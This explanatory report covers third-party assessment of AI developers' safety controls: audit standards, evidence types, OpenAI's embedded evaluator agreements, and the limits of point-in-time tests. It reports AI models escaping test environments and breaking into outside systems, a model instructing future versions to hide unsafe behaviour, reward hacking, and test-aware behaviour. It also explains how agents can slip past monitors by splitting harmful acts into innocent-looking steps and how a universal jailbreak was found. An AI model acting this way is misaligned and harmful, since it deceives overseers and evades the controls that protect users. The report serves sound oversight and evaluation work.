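# Third-party assessment of AI developers' safety controls and reliance on test results

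## What does it mean to say that a safety control works?

Companies that build advanced AI models use safety controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or correct harmful behaviour by a model or its users. Examples include limits on who may use a model, filters that block certain requests, programs that monitor what the model does, and written procedures for staff to follow when a monitoring program raises an alarm. Developers still do much of the testing themselves, but they increasingly also bring in an assessor, a person or body outside the company that examines its controls.

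On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that turns this practice into a public promise. It bears the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* both reproduce most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

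1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they act as their makers want) during training and deployment. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes whatever is wrong.
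3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that fixes happen.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

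The Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the text says only that legislation may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method; the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. So for now, the companies and the assessors they engage decide what "operating as intended" means.

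The phrase "operating as intended" has at least two readings. Narrowly, it means that a control runs as its written description specifies; broadly, it means that the control achieves what its designers wanted, which is less harm. The Accord also promises to give the public confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended, which favours the broad reading. But an assessor could truthfully report that a control operates as intended in the narrow sense without addressing whether it reduces harm.

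### Design, operation and effect

Financial auditors have settled terms for part of this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, sets *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of a firm's internal controls over its accounts. The standard distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective, and could prevent or detect the errors or fraud it is aimed at, if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as written. Its operation is effective if it runs as designed and the people running it have that competence and authority. AI safety needs a third claim, that the control reduced the risk.

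An example of an imaginary company will help distinguish the three. Its engineers use coding agents, AI models that write and run software with little supervision, inside the company's own network. The company worries that an agent might copy passwords, switch off logging or access a system it isn't authorized to use. So it runs an automated monitor, software (here another AI model) that reads the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones. Each flag goes to the security staff as an alert. Staff must open the alert within an hour, decide whether the agent did anything harmful and, if so, stop the agent.

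An assessor judging the design would ask whether the monitor receives every command or only those that pass through one tool, whether its instructions cover the acts the company fears, whether the staff have the authority to halt an agent, and whether an hour is soon enough. Suppose the answers are good, and the company has also tested the monitor on 100 harmful sessions written by its own staff, of which it flagged 95. The harm in those sessions took several hours to unfold, so an hour seems soon enough.

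Operation concerns what happened afterwards, such as whether the monitor ran every day, including the weekend when a server failed, and whether staff opened the alerts in time. Exceptions are easy to confuse with deviations. An exception is a recorded case that needs review, such as an alert, an override, an approved departure from a rule or an incident. A deviation is a case, found in a sample, in which someone or something failed to carry out the control properly. An alert is an exception, but a normal one, since the monitor is supposed to raise alerts. An analyst closing the alert without reading it is a deviation.

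The PCAOB asks for reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance, and says that an individual control can count as effective even if its operation shows some deviations. Under its standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working.

A safety control can be well designed on paper and still fail in operation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. Investigators found that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

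The imaginary company does better than Equifax. In one month its agents complete 200,000 sessions, the monitor sends 400 alerts, and staff open every one within the hour and follow the procedure to the letter. Now suppose, as no one at the company can see, that 50 of those sessions were harmful. Only 10 of them are among the 400 alerts. The real agents had spread each harmful act over many innocent-looking commands, which the staff who wrote the trial sessions had not thought to do. The monitor's miss rate, the share of truly harmful cases that it fails to flag, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. And in 5 of the 10 cases it did flag, the agent had finished before anyone opened the alert. The share of harmful sessions that the control stopped is a product of three things:

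share flagged × share of those handled correctly × share of those handled in time = 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

A test of operating effectiveness mostly measures the middle term, and here it gives a perfect score to a control that stopped one in ten harmful sessions.

By the letter of the PCAOB's definition, a monitor like this failed on design and the third claim is redundant, since a well-designed control has to be able to detect what it is aimed at. But the way auditors usually check design can miss this failure. Under the standard, walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a transaction through the company's process while asking questions, watching and reading documents, are ordinarily enough to evaluate design. This is reasonable for many accounting controls. If no payment can leave without two signatures, a careful reader of the rule can work out which payments it will stop. Nobody can work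 out from an AI monitor's instructions how often it will recognise a harmful session, because that depends on what the agents do and has to be measured. An assessor can therefore follow the accepted procedure for design, find nothing wrong and still be mistaken about the monitor's effect.

A month without a known failure also does not show that a control works. In financial auditing, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail, not on whether a misstatement has occurred. This caution matters even more for a monitor, because its misses produce no alerts. The company's records for the month would show only the 10 harmful sessions that the monitor flagged, all of them handled by staff.

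### Testing the model and testing its controls

Much of what people call AI safety testing measures what a model can do rather than whether its safety controls work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member AI developers' practices, describes a two-stage process. A capability assessment determines whether a model crosses some threshold of danger, for instance whether it could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds mitigations (safety controls), and a mitigation assessment evaluates whether they are effective and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

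The two assessments can call for different versions of the model. An assessor measuring what a model can do may want a version with limited safety training, since refusals would hide the underlying ability. An assessor testing whether the safeguards hold needs a version with representative safeguards in place. The result of one assessment is little help in predicting the result of the other. For example, a company that learns its coding agent can break into servers still does not know whether its monitor would detect a break-in.

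While models were weak, developers could argue for safety mostly from capability tests, because a model that cannot do something needs no control to stop it. Gomez and colleagues argue that this reasoning reaches its limits as models cross higher thresholds. In December 2025, they also found little evidence that assurance at the leading developers extended beyond particular capabilities and safeguards to the organisational controls around them. They use the term "system-level audit" for a review of monitoring, access limits and incident response. They value such an audit because it takes place in the live environment, where it can check whether the logs capture the relevant interactions, whether the alerts give staff something to act on, and whether the response team can contain a problem under real conditions. They acknowledge that it can establish whether the company would detect a jailbreak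 (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

### What outside assessors add, and what internal audit does

The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun key tests with the same prompts and scoring, which is most useful when a result is close to a threshold. The assessor may instead review the method, for example by asking whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. Or the assessor may check the whole argument from evidence to conclusion for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. At the imaginary company, confirmation would involve rerunning the 100 trial sessions and checking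 whether they resemble what a misbehaving agent would do. The rerun would presumably reproduce the figure of 95, so only the second check would have a chance of exposing the problem.

In a robustness assessment, the outside assessors choose their own methods, including adversarial testing, where they try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. They might write new harmful sessions and keep changing them until one got past the monitor, and an imaginative tester would probably try splitting the harmful act into small steps. The results depend heavily on who is testing, as the Forum acknowledges, and even expert teams may miss a new method of attack. A successful attack is firm evidence of a gap, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

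In supplementation, by contrast, the outsider lends the developer expertise or labor, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test. This can improve the test considerably, but it contributes to the developer's claims more than it checks them. A reader who sees an outside name in a safety report should therefore find out which function the outsider performed.

The Forum's account comes from the companies under assessment, and the Forum says that outside work complements internal processes but does not replace them. It accepts that outsiders may test whether some safeguards "function as intended", but the methods it sets out are mostly ways of probing a model, a safeguard or an argument. It hardly covers checks on whether a control operated throughout a period, such as whether staff opened their alerts every day from January to June, though checks of this kind are routine for financial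 auditors.

The Accord's second layer, the internal team, comes closer to that routine work. Its natural model is internal audit, a function inside a company that reviews governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, internal audit is supposed to have unrestricted access to company information, and staff who stay in place can learn how a safety process works in practice and follow up on repairs. But outsiders may doubt its findings because the company is assessing itself, and auditors recruited from the safety teams may end up examining controls they recently helped to build. An external assessor is more visibly independent, but it knows the systems less well, and the developer risks a leak whenever it shares information with the assessor. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an assessment external, because a company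 can hire one to do its internal audit, and the firm then still works to a plan that the company's board has approved.

Each can rely on the other's work. To rely on evidence is to treat it as good enough to support a conclusion without repeating the work behind it. The PCAOB lets an external auditor use the work of internal auditors to the extent that they are competent and objective, and neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the external auditor has to do personally. An assessor of the imaginary company might reasonably accept the internal team's count of late alerts but insist on measuring the miss rate independently.

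### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB's standard ranks four kinds of evidence for tests of controls by how much they ordinarily prove, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance.

Inquiry means asking people. An assessor who asks the analysts how they handle alerts will learn things that no log contains, such as which alerts everyone considers noise. But the analysts may be mistaken, may have an interest in the answer, or may recite the written procedure instead of describing what they do. Under the PCAOB's rule, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. AI assessments rely on inquiry more than this rule suggests they should. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked mainly from the company's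 responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive underlying evidence.

Observation is better because the assessor sees the control happen. But an afternoon spent with an analyst is evidence only about that afternoon, and people tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

Records cover the nights and weekends when no assessor was present, which is the main reason to rank inspection above observation. How much they prove depends on what they contain. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American association of the auditing profession, warns about controls that consist of one person reviewing something, as alert handling does. A reviewer's sign-off is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review was effective. A ticket with the label "benign" and a time stamp shows only that someone applied the label at that time. The auditor needs evidence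 of the steps: what the reviewer looked at, what seemed unusual, how the reviewer investigated it and why the conclusion followed. If the company's ticketing system has no field for any of this, the assessor has little to inspect, however diligent the analysts were.

Re-performance means doing the control again. The assessor judges a session from its raw record, without seeing the analyst's verdict, and then compares the two verdicts. The assessor can also run old sessions through the monitor again. Re-performance is the strongest of the four methods because it does not depend on anyone's account of what happened. It is less exact for AI models than for a ledger, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier models are not deterministic, so the same test can give a different result on a second run. The choice of sessions matters more than this variation. An assessor who repeats the review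 of the 400 alerts is testing the analysts, and will find that they did well. The 40 missed sessions are among the 199,600 that the monitor let through, so to find them the assessor must judge sessions that nobody at the company had a reason to open.

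## Who assesses the controls, and on what terms?

The developer holds the logs, so it must share them before an assessor can judge the sessions that a monitor let through. Most outside assessment of AI companies happens by invitation. The company and the assessor agree on which models the assessor may test, which records it may read, which employees it may question and what it may publish. These terms limit what even a very good assessor can find out.

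### The assessors and their funding

Research groups, many of them non-profits, do much of the most closely watched work. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which focuses on the risk of humans losing control of AI, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Apollo Research studies whether models scheme, or covertly work against what their developers intend. Groups like these are good at inventing tests for misbehaviour that has no standard test yet, but they are small, and funding can be a worry. In December 2024, Apollo Research already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024).

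METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one reason to be lenient with a developer. But it still needs the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model, and it has accepted strict conditions in return. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, so readers can take it into account, though they cannot know what METR would have written without the approval requirement. The developers covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose.

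Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' fees. But a change of government can change their priorities. They can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that non-profits don't have, which makes them particularly useful for judging whether a model would help someone cause serious harm.

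Commercial evaluators sell tests, tools or expertise. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes its answer. Others run cybersecurity tests, which have shown that an assessor also has to contain the model during the test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries. Some of these tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so a mistake in the set-up can be dangerous. An earlier ITPro report, linked in its article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at the testing firm Irregular.

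Audit and certification firms know how to test whether a control ran throughout a period, sample records, and document their work so that someone else can check it. Their traditional work has not taught them how to elicit unwanted behavior from a model. The company being assessed normally pays them, as it does for its financial audit.

### The September pledge

Until recently, companies brought in outside assessors shortly before a model's release, after most of its training. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field consider this too late, because it misses misbehaviour that emerges during training or while the company uses the model internally. The argument became stronger in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many researchers,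 including Apollo's, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the incident. Nobody can test that belief, and outsiders might have missed the problem, as OpenAI's staff did.

Anthropic then pledged to host embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company and on its systems, and to give them the access an employee has. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

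The phrase has no settled definition, but the assessors have a fairly clear idea of what they want. Apollo asks for all useful data, logs and documentation, including anything unfavourable that the developer would prefer to hide. In October, METR asked for the kind of access to code, including the training code, and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down. The score means little if the developer trained the model on that test, and only someone who can look through the training data will know whether it did.

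Companies have their own reason for holding back. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worry that evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. An outsider who sees how one laboratory trains its models learns something valuable to its competitors, and the few expert groups tend to work with several laboratories at once.

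Anthropic was the first to have the idea of hosting outside assessors with an employee's access, but when OpenAI's first agreements came in mid-November, TecnoAndroid wrote that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on it. Outsiders did continue to study Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentions, among outside evaluators' findings, a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models. Such a report can be valuable without fulfilling a pledge to give assessors that access.

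### The October dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals are relevant to outside assessment because Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went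 beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for that reason.

The researchers call the stated reason a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)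 describes a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in which the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not specified the breach in public, and the researchers say they weren't told what it was either. Mowshowitz observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this reflects OpenAI's reputation and doesn't show what happened.

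Either account is bad for assessors, at least in the short run. If OpenAI is right, three people central to its safety work broke the rules on what outsiders may see, and the company has grounds to tighten them. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for helping an assessor. An employee who doesn't know which account is true, or exactly what the rules allow, will probably say less to the next assessor. Wang made a similar point when she wrote that, after the dismissals, her former colleagues knew they could be next but had not been told why.

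The letter also asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed and was finalising contracts with assessors. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Five weeks later OpenAI announced four organisations, including METR, though METR's task was narrower than the one it had asked for.

### OpenAI's four agreements

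OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. OpenAI presented its agreements with them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it did so.

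The four have quite different jobs. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt shapes what it does later. METR may sample versions of the model saved during the run and read records of the model's attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run, and its remit includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The brief is unusually open but covers only one run. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

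Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), a selection of the tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may also run some of their own tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

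Goodfire's researchers will analyse the inner workings of models during training, to help monitor and debug the runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is supplementation in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, so it is useful to OpenAI but not much of a check on it. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but it is still awkward for a company to independently assess a possible buyer.

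OpenAI's protocols for the programme include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which are minimum waits before someone moves from one role to another. A cool-off period can stop an assessor from taking OpenAI's secrets straight to a rival. It can also stop an assessor from being lenient in the hope of a job at OpenAI, and only this second use protects the people who read the assessment.

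### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is the most useful to examine because OpenAI and Apollo have written down what it is meant to test. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models attempt to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The worry has some basis in OpenAI's own finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

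Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three.

For the first claim, OpenAI will provide relevant training code and data, along with results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning traces. Apollo can also query versions of the model from partway through training. It could then search for attempts in which the model bypassed a check and earned a high reward for doing so. A single clear case would be strong evidence against the claim. Supporting the claim is harder, since it requires confidence that Apollo looked at every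 kind of task where such a reward could occur. If everyone involved wrongly dismisses a batch of tasks as irrelevant, nobody will examine the rewards in it.

More access would help less with the second claim. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's behaviour changes with its awareness of being tested. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues for deeper access on the grounds that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test might look harmless during the test and behave differently afterwards. How much a clean result on the second claim shows therefore depends on whether the models took the tests for real work, which Apollo has to establish separately.

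The third claim is about what models did, so the selection of records matters most for this claim. An assessor who read only flagged sessions would never see cases like the 40 that the imaginary company's monitor missed. The access OpenAI lists for the first stage of Apollo's work includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. A large sample of ordinary internal sessions would be more useful for assessing the third claim.

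The fourth claim supports the third. Much of the search for subversion consists of reading chains of thought for signs of bad intent. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, then finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that it didn't try. A reader of the second report should therefore look at the result on detectability first, and trust the result on internal use only as far as the detectability result supports it.

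### How the terms limit the conclusions

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Such limits are normal, since no assessor can look at everything, but they mean that a good result can honestly be reported only as "we found no attempts in these models between these dates". Suppose the imaginary company opened its logs from January to March and gave its agents new tools in April. The assessor's report could be entirely correct and still contain no information about the agents now in use.

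OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to check. Apollo can see that something is missing and record the reason OpenAI gave, but it usually can't tell whether that was the true reason without seeing the missing item. Training methods are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so the exception for intellectual property could restrict Apollo most when it assesses the first claim, about training.

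Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. If OpenAI refuses a request that Transluce considers important, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

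OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Even if everyone acts in good faith, an approved list mostly covers the people the company already thinks are relevant, and the person who knows about an unexpected failure may be on another team. After the October dismissals, that person also has reason to hesitate before approaching an assessor, because OpenAI will hear about it.

 

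An approved list mostly covers people the company already thinks are relevant, but the person who knows about an unexpected failure may work on another team. After the October dismissals, that person also has reason to hesitate before approaching an assessor if OpenAI will hear about it.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs, but otherwise needs OpenAI's formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

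The rule resembles good auditing practice, since the PCAOB also bars auditors from basing a conclusion on inquiry alone. In an audit of financial controls, the auditor must also obtain written representations from management. If management refuses, the PCAOB treats this as a limit on the scope of the audit, and the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. If OpenAI refuses, by contrast, Apollo can still publish with a caveat. That gives the public more information than silence would, but OpenAI faces milder consequences for refusing than an audited company does.

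Redaction affects the reader more than the assessor. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Outside experts may then be unable to check the reasoning and have to decide how far to trust Apollo. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are still better than those of a pilot in July and August, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

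Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released models, although a company's newest and least familiar models are often unreleased. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, but the public would not learn from the report if the internal model behaved worse than the released ones.

OpenAI also reviews and approves each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable when these people will handle unreleased models. But screening would seriously limit the assessment if OpenAI used it to keep out its sharper critics. A public record of rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them would make that easier to detect.

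### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The agreements fall short of "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx complains that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal chat. Slack messages would show what worried staff before anyone wrote a formal report, and so where an assessor should look. Korbak, writing after his dismissal, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

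Mother Jones goes further and argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The objection is sound on independence, but it doesn't make the findings worthless. A serious fault found under restrictive terms still counts, but a result of no faults is harder to trust because the terms may have kept the assessor from finding them.

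Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims at issue. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

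Some of this is persuasive. An assessor with a specific question may learn more from the right training records than from months of reading chat, and a first attempt will have gaps. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised. The field also has at least one standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, at least for this first phase.

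### Independence, competence and the audit firms

Audit firms object more generally that the White House Accord defines neither independence nor competence. Under its wording, a company could count almost any outside body as its external auditor or evaluator. Goodfire's debugging work and METR's search for missed failures might both qualify, though they give the public very different things.

Financial auditing faces this problem too, because the client pays the auditor. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, requires the lead audit partner to change every five years, and makes audit team members wait a year before taking certain top finance posts at the client. No comparable law governs the four agreements at OpenAI.

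The audit firms have a commercial interest in the objection. A definition of independence and competence modelled on their profession would favour them in a new market and could shut out small research groups, which have no licences but know far more about how models misbehave. The objection can still be correct. A sensible definition of competence would probably have to cover both testing models and testing whether an organisation's controls ran, and few bodies can do both.

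### Legal duties

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

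American state law has relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed the assessors themselves. As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and that certified developers get some protection in civil lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek assessment, but also to choose the least demanding assessor.

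## What does a test at one point in time show?

Outside testers often get only a few days with a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and for two of those days it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. This was a point-in-time test, which examines a model or control as it stood on one date or in one short window. How much a clean result proves depends on how the testers worked and whether they tested what people actually use.

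### How testers run a safeguard test

Testers first need a claim that a test result could contradict. "The model is safe" is too vague, but "A skilled attacker with one week cannot get the model to write working attack software" is specific enough to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well a safeguard resists attack, and comparisons between models. To compare models, testers must use the same set-up for each, even if no model performs at its best in that set-up. To test a claim about a safeguard, they must use the strongest credible attack from the kind of adversary the claim is about.

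The testers should then define what they are testing by recording the model version, the tools it can use, the safeguards switched on and the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its task, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. The model's name isn't enough, because it can cover more than one version. The Astra card warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

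The testers' skill, time and budget can also change the result a great deal. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised a model's budget in simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests. It drew out prohibited content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts had built their own harness to strengthen the attack. If they had only typed prompts and found no jailbreak, the test would have supported the much narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting. OpenAI also warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger.

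Automatic scoring of test attempts can be badly wrong. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate from the raw scores was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes were reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Safeguard tests can be scored wrongly in a similar way. If an attack fails because the test environment lacks a file, a careless scorer will credit the safeguard with stopping it.

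Finally, the developer fixes the faults and the testers try again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and new rounds of automated attacks. Both are necessary, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact prompts that worked last time without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI sensibly took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

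### The zero-failure bound

If the retest finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The zero-failure bound is the highest rate consistent with that result at a chosen confidence level.

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of attempts that would get past the safeguard. The safeguard stops any one attempt with probability 1 − p, so it stops n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, find the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

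(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 5% or more, 59 trials without a failure would occur at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. To calculate that probability, the assessor would also have to judge, before the test, how likely various failure rates were.

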